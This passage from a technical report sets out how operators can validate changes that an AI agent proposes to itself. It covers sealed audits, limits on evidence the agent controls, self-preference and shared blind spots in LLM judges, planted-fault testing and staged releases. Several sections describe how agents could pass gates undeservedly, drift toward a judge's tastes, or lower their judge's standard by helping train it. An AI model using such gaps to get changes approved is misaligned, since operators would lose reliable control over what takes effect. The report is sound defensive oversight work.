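| Accept every change | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Accept or reject using the agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Accept or reject using the sealed audit (SEAL) | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

SEAL raised the average by 7.7 points, but a gate that used the agent's own tests raised it by 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to reject a change and keep the old version. The independent audit added the other 1.5 points, and one of the four models did slightly better without it. In the main experiment, the audit beat the self-test gate by much more, an average of about 12 points for the five models that completed both, but the number of proposals may have differed there.

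Sealing an audit keeps the agent from influencing it, but the audit can still be wrong. In a longer Breakout run, SEAL accepted a second version because its audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, while its score in the hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The agent didn't cause this error. The audit was a small sample of games and happened to rank the two versions in the wrong order. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored only 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit, so the agent's hidden evaluation score stayed at 13.8.

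### A limit on evidence from the agent

Guo and colleagues also state a general limit on what an operator can learn from evidence that the agent controls, including its tests, their results and its explanations. A change is harmful if it lowers real performance and good otherwise. P₊ is the distribution of the agent's evidence when a change is good, and P₋ is the distribution when it is harmful. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

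The limit follows in three steps. A gate that sees only this evidence must reject some set of possible outcomes, R. Then:

- share of good changes rejected: α = P₊(R)
- share of harmful changes accepted: β = 1 − P₋(R)
- α + β = 1 − [P₋(R) − P₊(R)] ≥ 1 − TV

The last step holds because the difference in brackets can never exceed TV.

Suppose 95% of good refund rules pass the agent's own tests, but so do 75% of harmful ones, and the agent supplies no other useful evidence. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results of good and harmful rules is then 0.2, so however an operator uses those results, the share of good rules rejected and the share of harmful rules accepted must add up to at least 80%. Accepting only the rules that pass means rejecting 5% of good rules and accepting 75% of harmful ones. An operator who wants to accept at most 5% of harmful rules has to reject at least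 75% of good ones.

If 20% of proposed changes are good, requiring changes to pass these tests raises the share of good ones among those accepted to only 24%. A separate audit that passes 90% of good changes and 20% of harmful ones would, on its own, raise it to 53%. Asking the agent for a longer justification helps only if its justifications for good changes differ noticeably from those for harmful ones.

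The agent's evidence still has some value despite the limit. If a change crashes the program, the agent's own tests will usually show it, and TV is then close to 1. The difficulty is with mistakes that the agent doesn't recognise as mistakes.

### One model in several roles

An operator can write the tests and still get little independent evidence if one language model drafts the refund rule, plays the customers and judges the conversations. Suppose the company refunds goods within 30 days of delivery, but the model reads the policy as 30 days from the order. The draft rule refuses a customer whose parcel arrived late, the simulated customer accepts the refusal, and the judge marks the request as correctly resolved. The test misses the error, even though nobody tampered with it, because all three roles rely on the same misreading.

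Using a same-family judge can cause three separate problems:

- Self-preference: the judge rates its own model's output higher than equally good output from elsewhere.
- Family preference: the judge does the same for other models from its developer's line.
- Shared blind spots: the judge misses the same defects as the model that proposed the change, whoever wrote the text it is judging.

The two kinds of preference matter less for approving a change to an agent than for ranking different companies' models. For example, a new refund rule leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a judge that overrates this model's replies overrates both versions of the agent, and much of the error cancels. The error does not cancel if the candidate runs on a different model, or if the change moves the agent's writing towards a style the judge scores higher. Shared blind spots are a greater danger for an ordinary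 edit, because they make the judge miss a defect that only the candidate has.

### Evidence for self-preference and family preference

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question. To separate bias from quality, the study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven judges. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

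The effect appeared even though the judges did not know who had written each answer, so removing names from transcripts does not fix it. Revealing the names on a subset of questions slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A review by physicians was still incomplete, so it is unclear whether the judges or the rest of the panel came closer to expert opinion.

The researchers also found that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They note that this figure can't separate family preference from self-preference, because it includes each model's own answer. The two averages together allow a rough estimate of each. Let a be the advantage an answer gets from its own model and b the advantage it gets from the other model in the family, both compared with outside families. Then (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The first average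 compares a model with seven others, one of them its relative, so a − b/7 = 1.22. This gives about 1.4 places for a and 1.2 for b. An operator who replaces the agent's own model with its sibling as judge would therefore remove little of the bias.

Precise grading criteria do not remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or passing a particular unit test. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. It still judged 97% of all tests correctly, so the bias affected few verdicts. On written instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear preference for their own output.

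Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated judges' preference for their own model family by never letting a model judge its own answers. They used four families of older open models and 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. For each family's answers, they compared the support from that family's judge with the support from the other three judges. All four families showed a preference, from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families does not separate bias from answer quality. That measure made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, largely because Qwen's answers were better.

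Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge cut it by 61%, which suggests that judges favour text resembling what they would have written. An agent that keeps the edits its judge likes may therefore drift towards the judge's style without serving customers any better. Judges may also favour longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher, though some longer answers may have been better.

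### Evidence that judge quality explains much of the effect

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies. They measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge voted for that answer just as often, self-preference could not be the reason.

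On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers 32.9% of the time, but chose other models' inferior answers slightly more often. Some larger models did show a real preference. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own inferior answers to general-knowledge questions 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

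The method may understate the problem for someone choosing a judge. If the replacement answers come from models in the judge's own family, the control removes family preference along with ordinary error. Ordinary error also matters, because a judge that passes a bad refund rule out of incompetence does as much damage as one that passes it out of preference.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. After allowing for how attractive each model's text was to all five, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The effect for two models from the same company was slightly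 negative, but a single pair is weak evidence about model families.

In the same data, all five models shared a much larger bias. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. A panel with one judge from each model family would still have favored GPT-4's descriptions, unlike the human judges.

These results are compatible because the studies used different models and tasks. Ansari and colleagues tested the newest models and found self-preference in every one, but they had no known correct ranking to compare against. Roytburg and colleagues had correct answers for many of their tasks, but the models they tested were mostly older and smaller. An operator should expect some self-preference in a current model, with the amount varying by judge, and should also check whether the judge can do the task.

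### Shared blind spots

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, provide evidence on blind spots that self-preference can't explain. They took strong answers to difficult questions and planted an error in each, such as a reversed condition in code. A model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. When the model fixed the error only with feedback, a good judge should prefer the corrected revision.

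When the small model Qwen3-8B judged pairs of its own revisions, it chose the corrected one 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-8B did worse because it had trouble seeing errors that it had also failed to fix. A preference for its own text doesn't explain the gap, since it wrote both revisions.

The stronger judge didn't help when a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the revisions. As judges, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 54.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6%. The two may make the same mistakes because they belong to the same family, or the remaining errors may have been hard for any model. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it included no equally strong judge from another family.

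In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time when it could fix the planted error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback. A model's average accuracy as a judge therefore overstates how well it will judge its own proposals, since an agent that unknowingly drafts a defective refund rule has already missed the defect once.

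Adding judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of harmful changes, and the operator rejects a change if any of them objects. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a harmful change 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All three judges then miss the 10% of harmful changes that fall in it. On the other 90%, each judge misses one change in nine, so all three miss another 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.1% of harmful changes. Together they miss about 10.1%, almost 13 times as many as independent judges would.

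A fourth judge with the same blind spot would lower this figure only to 10.0%. A program that checks the refund against the policy and misses 30% of harmful changes is less accurate than any of the judges, but adding it instead would lower the figure to about 3%, provided its misses are unrelated to theirs.

Rejecting a change when any judge objects also blocks some good changes. If each of the three judges independently objects to 10% of good changes, together they reject 27% of them. A majority vote would reject fewer good changes, but it would let through 10.4% of harmful ones even with independent judges, and 13.1% with the shared blind spot.

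### Evaluators that change along with the agent

In some systems, the same model underlies the agent, its practice environment and its grader. *WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent that browsed real websites, as the judge of which sessions had succeeded, and as the starting point for a world model that predicts the next web page. The researchers trained the agent on the sessions judged successful and the world model on recorded sessions. The world model then generated further practice sessions, which Llama also graded.

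GPT-4o, which comes from a different company than Llama, measured progress by grading the agent on 473 tasks on real websites. The agent's success rate rose from 33.0% to 38.7% after the first round of training, stayed there for two more rounds, and then reached 42.5% with the simulated practice sessions. Since GPT-4o had no part in training, the agent could not have raised this score merely by learning to produce what Llama rates highly.

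A later experiment did not keep that separation. Before each step, the agent proposed up to three actions, the world model predicted where they would lead, and GPT-4o chose the most promising. Success rose 8.9 points to 51.4%, but GPT-4o was also the final grader, so part of the increase may come from choosing actions that GPT-4o rates highly rather than actions that complete the task. A third model or a human check on a sample of sessions could have shown whether this happened.

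Guo and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, on agents and evaluators that evolve together. This design is attractive because a fixed test becomes less informative once the agent passes nearly all of it, but it also means that scores from different rounds aren't based on the same standard. If last month's judge gave the refund agent 78% and this month's gives the candidate 84%, the agent may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient.

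The operator can check whether the candidate has improved by having the new judge score the incumbent too. If the incumbent also gets 84%, the candidate has gained nothing. Changes to the judge should be approved separately, using cases whose correct verdicts people have already established, and should never take effect in the same step as a change to the agent. Otherwise an agent that helps train its judge can raise its score by lowering the standard.

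### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it can still miss | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable checks | Preference and blind spots, where code can settle the question | Anything nobody wrote a check for | Does the ledger show the right payment? |
| Judges from other families | Self-preference, family preference and some blind spots | Tastes and errors that most language models share | Did the agent explain a refusal clearly? |
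| Human labels | Errors that language models share | Cases where people disagree or lack the facts | Did a disputed claim deserve a refund? |
| Sealed audit | The agent's influence over the test | Errors in the audit's own cases or scoring | Hidden requests that decide whether a rule takes effect |

Executable checks should come first wherever possible. Pombal and colleagues had judges predict whether code would pass a test, which running the code would have shown without bias. For refunds, a program can compare the delivery date with the 30-day limit, which would have exposed the misreading that the drafter, customer and judge all shared. The agent must not write this program, because the program may then contain the same misreading.

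Judges from other model families are useful for assessing qualities that code can't measure, such as clarity and tone. In Pombal and colleagues' test on written instructions, a committee of five judges from five families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but still showed some self-preference. The quality of the judges mattered more than the diversity of their families, so the strongest available judge from another family is a better choice than a weak one picked only for being different.

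The judge should also see each pair of conversations in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Counting these pairs as ties removes the effect of order but also discards any real preference the judge had between the answers. A judge that reverses itself this often will need many more conversations to detect a small gain.

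People can correct errors that language models share, but their labels are noisy. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers and had to exclude one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparing long technical answers was too difficult for their annotators. People do better with narrow questions about facts they can look up, such as whether a particular customer was entitled to a refund. The operator can have staff answer that question for a random sample of sessions, plus those where the judges disagree. The random sample is essential because the judges can all make the same mistake, and checking only their disagreements would miss it.

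Complaints from real customers are another source of human evidence. Given feedback from real users' conversations, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the problems those users had raised, compared with 70% without it. These figures are less certain than those for planted errors, because the automatic grading agreed only weakly with human annotators. Still, users seem to notice problems that a model misses when it reviews its own work. Complaints about the incumbent can supply new test cases, but they can't reveal defects that only the candidate has.

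Sealing a test controls only who can influence it, so it works best with independent scoring. SEAL's audit, for example, used the games' own scores. A sealed audit scored by a judge from the agent's model family would hide the cases from the agent but keep the blind spots the two models share. For a change to the wording of replies, test requests hidden from the agent and a strong judge from another family may be enough. For a change to payment rules, the operator should also require evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, such as the payment ledger or staff verdicts on individual claims.

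## Testing the validation procedure itself

A validation procedure can let harmful changes through and block helpful ones. The operator can't tell from its records how often this happens, because they show a simulated gain for every proposal but rarely the deployed gain. To estimate the error rates, the operator can submit changes whose effects are already known and count the wrong verdicts. The test should cover the whole procedure, including the simulator, the judge, the acceptance rule and any human sign-off, since one part may correct another's mistakes or add to them.

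### The measures to report

For example, the simulator predicted a gain for all of the refund agent's five earlier changes except the shorter greeting. If the procedure accepts any change with a simulated gain of at least 4 points, it accepts the order lookup, the photograph request and the automatic payments, whose real effects were +4, +2 and −3 points. It rejects the clearer refusals and the shorter greeting, whose real effects were +1 and −1.

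| Measure | Definition | Five refund changes |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Share of harmful changes that the procedure accepts | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| False rejection rate | Share of helpful changes that it rejects | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Sign agreement | Share of changes whose simulated and deployed gains have the same sign, leaving out zeros | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Reversal rate | Share of changes with a positive simulated gain that have a negative deployed gain | 1 of 4 (25%) |
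| Selection regret | Deployed gain of the best option minus that of the chosen one | 4 − (−3) = 7 points |

The last three definitions follow Wang and colleagues. Regret here is calculated for an operator who adopts only the change with the highest simulated gain, the automatic payments. Keeping the incumbent also counts as an option, because otherwise a procedure that picks the least harmful of several bad changes would have zero regret.

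*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), an independent researcher's study of acceptance rules, counts accepted changes that bring no gain separately from those that cause a loss. An operator should also decide in advance how to count changes that have no effect, because an agent may propose many of them.

### Submitting an unchanged agent

The easiest test is to submit a copy of the incumbent as a new version. Its true gain is zero, so any pass must be due to chance or a fault in the procedure. With a false-pass rate of 5%, 200 such submissions on fresh requests should produce about 10 passes. Chance alone would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. An operator who sees that many should look for something that favours whichever version is labelled "candidate". For example, the candidate's conversation may always come second, where the judge scores it higher, or the candidate may always run after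 the incumbent has filled in a missing customer record.

The two copies can face the same customers, but each needs its own random draws for the language model's replies. If they share those draws too, every pair of runs will be identical and the test can't fail.

Some rules, such as the sealed audit's, tolerate small losses, so they should pass an unchanged agent. For these rules, the test shows how often noise alone causes a rejection.

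ZayxShawn ran a similar test in which small Qwen2.5 models revised their own instructions when no large improvement was available. One rule adopted any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. It adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. Of these, 72% to 100% brought no gain on 120 separate problems, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. A rule based on e-values adopted almost no edits.

A no-op control applies the same idea to a whole self-improvement system. Such a system usually adds prompts, tools and retries, which could raise the score even if the agent never changed itself. Sengupta ran his system with these additions in place but every self-improvement algorithm switched off. On 52 programming tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28 on its own, 29 with the additions alone and 34 with the algorithms running too. The additions account for 1 of the 6 extra tasks and the algorithms for the other 5.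 With GLM 5.2, the algorithms raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28.

The design is sound, but each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta also ran the edit gate alone. It accepted no edits, so this was in effect a second run of the no-op control, and it solved 36 tasks. Two runs of essentially the same configuration differed by 7 tasks, more than the 5 credited to the algorithms. Across all the configurations, 17 tasks were always solved and 10 never were. If the other 25 were coin tosses, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks, and detecting a true gain of 5 would take at least four runs of each configuration. Sengupta could tell that the 36 was due to luck only because the system logged which edits it had accepted, so an operator should keep such a log too.

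### Planting changes with known effects

In mutation testing, software engineers check a test suite by inserting small faults into a program and counting how many the suite detects. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied this method to ten multi-agent systems. They produced 1,084 altered versions using 14 kinds of edit, such as removing a handover between agents or making a tool return errors. They ran each test three times on each version and took the majority result, because agents behave differently from run to run.

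The best of three ordinary test suites detected 71.7% of the faults from changes in the agents' use of tools and handovers. Under a safety criterion, which checks for forbidden tool calls, it detected only 55.9%. The ordinary suites did worst on removed restrictions, detecting 19% to 28%. In an airline example, the agent that answers general questions must not change seat bookings. Most customers' requests still succeed without that restriction, so a suite that measures task success is unlikely to detect its removal. The paper is inconsistent about whether removing a restriction is enough to let the forbidden call through, so some of these faults may have had little effect. The result still matters for the refund candidate, whose new rule also removes a restriction, the need for human approval.

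In mutation testing, a suite detects a fault if the altered version behaves differently. An approval procedure has to go further and reject the change. The operator should therefore submit planted changes through the normal route, without telling the judge or any human reviewer which ones they are. For the refund agent, the set might include these:

| Planted change | Where its effect appears | Correct verdict |
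|---|---|---|
| Stops looking up the order | Simulated resolution rate | Reject |
| Pays again if a customer repeats the request | Payment ledger | Reject |
| Looks up the order sooner, but lets every customer keep the goods | Resolution rate rises; the loss of stock is outside the simulator | Reject |
| Replaces words in the instructions with synonyms | Nowhere | No improvement |
| Repairs a fault that the operator put into the incumbent | Simulated resolution rate | Accept |

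The third change includes a visible benefit to test whether the validation procedure can detect the hidden harm. If the change only let customers keep the goods, its simulated gain would be about zero, and a procedure that requires an improvement would reject it without detecting any harm. With the benefit added, the score rises, and only a check that doesn't rely on the score can stop the change, such as having a reviewer examine what the new rule permits.

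The synonyms test for the opposite mistake. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines planted edits to an agent's instructions, tools, model and context. It notes that a well-designed agent should tolerate rewording but react when an instruction disappears. Before counting errors, the operator must also confirm that each planted fault has an effect. In the airline example, swapping two agents' instructions would have changed nothing because the instructions were identical.

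ZayxShawn used the method in the last row, giving the agent a harmful instruction that a later edit could remove. The rule that adopted any change with a higher score made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no gain and 10% to 33% did harm. The e-value rule adopted only the edit that removed the instruction. This was an easy test because that edit raised accuracy by 57 points for one model and 74 for another. With a milder fault worth about 18 points, the e-value rule gained an average of 14. The refund candidate gains only 6 points, so planted changes should have effects about as large as those of the changes the agent actually proposes.

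Planted faults can also expose bad protected cases. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in three software projects and examined tests that language models had written for the faulty code. Among faults that the developers' own tests had missed, a substantial share of the generated tests enforced the fault, treating the faulty behaviour as correct, and very few revealed it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the program to raise an error. Protected cases generated from a refund agent's current behaviour could have the same problem. If the incumbent wrongly refuses refunds for late parcels, a test that expects the refusal will block a candidate that correctly grants them.

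### What a clean result can support

Suppose the procedure rejects all 30 planted harmful changes. If its true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If the procedure rejects all thirty planted harmful changes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of harmful changes it would accept is still almost 10%. To bring that limit below 1%, the operator would need to plant 299 changes and see every one rejected. The limit applies only to harm like that in the planted set. Rejecting thirty crude faults is weak evidence that the procedure would catch subtle ones, and the test doesn't cover damage outside the simulator unless some of the planted changes cause it.

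The same calculation applies to published results. ZayxShawn reports no false adoptions among the five that the e-value rule made for each model. On its own, 0 out of 5 is compatible with up to 45% of such adoptions being false.

How much harm a given false acceptance rate causes depends on what the agent proposes. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are harmful, and the procedure accepts 10% of harmful changes and 80% of helpful ones:

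| | Proposed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 8 |
| Helpful | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 24 |

If 80 of 100 proposals are harmful, a procedure that stops 90% of harmful proposals and adopts 80% of helpful ones will adopt 8 harmful changes and 16 helpful ones, so a third of the adopted changes do harm. If only 40 of the proposals are harmful, the same procedure will adopt 4 harmful changes and 48 helpful ones, and about 8% of the adopted changes do harm. The first mix is realistic for some agents, since most of the later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were not improvements.

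If 80 of every 100 proposals were harmful, the operator would have to cut the false acceptance rate to about 2.2% to keep harmful changes below a tenth of adoptions. Rejecting all 30 of 30 planted changes is far too little evidence of a rate that low. The operator should also record the size of each effect, because 16 gains of 3 points can outweigh 8 losses of 1 point, while one bad payment rule can cancel all 16 gains.

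### Replaying changes with known results

Planted changes reflect what the operator thinks might go wrong, but past changes with measured results can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. To back-test the procedure, the operator restores the version in use before each change, submits the change to the current procedure and compares the verdict with what happened in real use. Changes that the operator used to tune the simulator aren't a fair test, because the simulator already fits them.

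The best source of real results to check a simulator against is A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. They measure a change before full adoption, so the records can include changes that the company later rejected. *SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to simulate people using a recommendation service, drew on 55 past A/B tests of recommendation strategies, whose main measure was the average number of pages that users visited. Few companies have that many tests, and even 55 leave considerable uncertainty. If a simulator correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 50 of them, or 91%, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 80% to 96%. The measured effects have margins of error too. If a change measured +1 point with a margin of 2, its true effect could be negative, so the test can't show whether the simulator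 got the sign right.

Operators sometimes report a different figure, the correlation between simulated and real scores across several agents. Suppose the company has tested five versions of its refund agent:

| Version | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 20% | 30% |
| Second prototype | 40% | 52% |
| First release | 60% | 70% |
| Incumbent | 70% | 80% |
| Incumbent with automatic payments | 67% | 88% |

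The correlation is 0.98, but the simulator gives the wrong result for the only decision the operator now faces. The correlation is high because the simulator distinguishes poor prototypes from good releases, which differ by up to 50 points, while the decision depends on a difference of 3 points. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 describes the extreme case. Across the five refund changes, the correlation between simulated and real gains is about zero.

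This is a reason to measure performance on gains, but training an evaluator specifically to predict gains doesn't necessarily make it better. Wang and colleagues found that, on cases unlike the training data, such an evaluator's sign agreement was 26 percentage points lower than that of an evaluator trained on whole policies.

### Swapping the judge or simulator

The evidence for a verdict is weak if the verdict depends on which judge or simulator the operator used. To test a judge, the operator can have another judge score the stored conversations from past proposals and count how many verdicts change. The operator can also have the original judge score them again, to estimate how many of the changes are noise. If 6 of 100 verdicts change when the original judge rescores the conversations and 18 change with the new judge, the choice of judge matters well beyond chance, and staff should examine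 the disputed cases to see which judge was right.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* reports that, during development, the language models judging the agent's work were biased against harmless, read-only tools that the harness had added, and lowered the agent's scores for using them. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% cited these tool calls as a reason for a lower score, and the judges gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. The researchers told the judges to treat the tools as neutral and left the harness unchanged. In 4,800 explanations sampled afterwards, the share fell to 0.17%, with one unjustified zero.

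The researchers argue that this noise could not directly make a rule permanent, because detecting a failure and accepting a rule are separate steps. But the acceptance step compares a session's original score with its replay score, and judges produce both. If a judge gave the original session an unjustified zero, an ordinary replay would look like a large improvement, and a useless rule could pass. An unjustified zero on replay could block a good rule. The researchers did not run the same proposals through the gate under both sets of instructions, so it is unknown how many verdicts the bias changed. They also did not measure how often repeated replays give the same verdict. The bias did not affect the benchmark results, which came from the benchmarks' own graders.

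Swapping the simulator requires new rollouts, and a verdict can change for trivial reasons. When Liu and colleagues used language models to simulate software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact reply for only 15% of failed calls, mainly because it left out the structure around the error message. It still predicted the records correctly every time. An agent that relies on the missing structure might fail in this simulator regardless of its refund rule.

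Agreement after a swap is also weak evidence if both simulators have the same defect. All seven models in that study usually got the records wrong when a call changed something, so a verdict that held with all of them could still be mistaken. At least one replacement should be of a different kind, such as the real payment code or people playing the customers.

### Keeping a final evaluation out of the loop

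The operator also needs a set of cases that never influences which changes take effect. A sealed audit doesn't meet this need because, although the agent can't see it, the operator still uses its results to decide what to adopt. Over many decisions, the adopted versions will tend to be those that happen to do well on the audit's particular cases. In ZayxShawn's experiments, 120 separate problems served only to measure the results, so they had no influence on which changes were adopted.

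The operator can use these cases for the regular comparison with an older version of the agent, which also shows whether the agent has improved by as much as the sum of its simulated gains. If the ten changes adopted since that version had simulated gains totalling 24 points, but the current agent is only 9 points better, the procedure has overstated the agent's progress.

A final evaluation is also subject to sampling error. If two versions get different results on 10% of 120 problems, the measured gain has a standard error of about 2.9 points. A change that truly improves the score by 2 points would then show no gain roughly 30% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly count it as a false adoption.

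If the operator adjusts the acceptance rule after seeing the results, the cases that produced those results have influenced acceptance, and the next evaluation needs new ones. Accidental exposure of test cases matters too. Wang and colleagues disclose that a technical trial run exposed two of the 120 test decisions in their redesigned driving experiment, and that they kept both and changed nothing afterwards. Two decisions could hardly explain so large an effect, but readers can judge that only because the paper reports the exposure.

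### When "deployment" is another simulation

Most of the 2026 studies that test approval procedures check them with a second simulated test instead of real use. For example, Wang and colleagues use a simulated deployment, Guo and colleagues use hidden Atari games, and ZayxShawn uses additional school mathematics and science questions. Sengupta and the harness researchers rely on benchmark graders.

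Such tests can expose lucky scores, changes tailored to visible cases and, if they include programmed opponents, some effects of adaptation. None of these studies measures how often the more accurate simulation is wrong about real use, how quickly real customers learn a new rule, or what damage neither simulation captures.

A false acceptance rate from such a study therefore measures disagreement between two tests. Suppose a procedure for validating changes to a refund agent agrees with a hidden simulation on 95% of changes, and the hidden simulation is right about real use for 90%. The procedure could be right about anywhere from 85% to 95% of changes, depending on which test is right when they disagree. If neither simulation includes dishonest customers, the hidden one will count approving an easily abused rule as correct. Finding the hidden simulation's accuracy requires measuring the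 effects of some changes with real customers.

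## Releasing an accepted change in stages

A simulator contains only the customers, requests and faults that someone put into it or that the logs included. Real use adds customers who respond to the new version, requests nobody anticipated, heavy traffic and outside services that fail mid-conversation. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as a separate benchmark because no recorded traffic fully matches it. An operator can collect evidence from live traffic without exposing every customer to an accepted change at once by releasing it in stages.

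| Stage | Who deals with the candidate | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen parallel run | Nobody | Crashes, slow replies, decisions that differ from the incumbent's | How customers react, including any deployment response |
| Small release | A few percent of customers | Real outcomes, common harms, gains of several points | Rare or late harms, most of the deployment response |
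| Wider release | A growing share | Rarer harms, effects on staff, customers who learn the new rule | Harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts |
| Rollback | Nobody, once complete | Whether the problem stops without the change | Damage already done |

### Running the candidate unseen

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shadow mode, in which the new version logs what it would have done while the old one still acts. The candidate refund agent receives a copy of each real message and may look up orders, but software blocks its replies and payments.

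For the new refund rule, such a run can also show whether the candidate's decisions are right, because the incumbent sends every small claim to a human. Suppose the candidate would have paid 900 of 1,000 small claims immediately, and staff refused 27 of those 900. If the staff were right, 3% of the immediate payments would have been mistakes, and the operator learns this without losing any money. The run can't show what customers would have done after an immediate payment, because they never received one. It also can't reveal a deployment response, however long it lasts, because customers can't learn a rule that never affects them.

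### How large the small release should be

By the same calculation as for planted changes, an operator who sees no occurrence of a harm in about 3,000 sessions can conclude with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. An operator who allows for one occurrence needs about 4,740 sessions to reach the same conclusion.

A company with 10,000 sessions a day would need 30 days to reach 3,000 sessions at 1% of traffic, or six days at 5%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends releasing a change to 5–10% of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours, which would give this company 500 to 2,000 sessions. If the harm never occurred in those sessions, its true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 for the smallest release and 1.5 in 1,000 for the largest.

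Several things can make 3,000 sessions too few:

- The harm may affect only some requests. If small claims make up a tenth of the total, 3,000 sessions include about 300 of them, which limits the rate among small claims only to 1 in 100.
- Sessions may be related. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns against treating several cases from one user as independent. If 600 customers account for all 3,000 sessions, the evidence could be worth as little as 600 independent sessions.
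- Staff may miss some occurrences. If they notice only half of the wrong payments, the operator needs 6,000 sessions.

Measuring the gain takes fewer sessions. About 860 for each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 76%.

Lonkar's framework also requires the candidate to stay unchanged during the release, so that the version in use is the one that passed the tests. Before the release, the operator sets the conditions for stopping it and gives someone the authority to do so. These are sensible precautions, but Lonkar tested only the framework's statistics, in a synthetic experiment without a real agent.

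*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes small releases of agent versions that staff at the bank Nubank developed. Staff launched each version of the card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic, then increased its share. The proportion of needs that customers resolved without a human rose by 29 percentage points compared with earlier versions. The same measure fell by 1.5 points for an agent that explains products, because requests to the language model temporarily failed. A simulator in which the model always responds would not have shown this fall. Gupta and colleagues also note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to humans, so an operator needs to watch the satisfaction score and the proportion of needs resolved without a human.

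Versions of the card-delivery agent that made fewer errors in offline tests also tended to satisfy customers more. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that offline tests reliably predict results in use. However, they had used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions, and their baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer customers to a human. The correlation therefore reflects large differences between versions and provides little evidence about whether the tests would detect a 6-point gain or a harmful edit.

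### Widening the release

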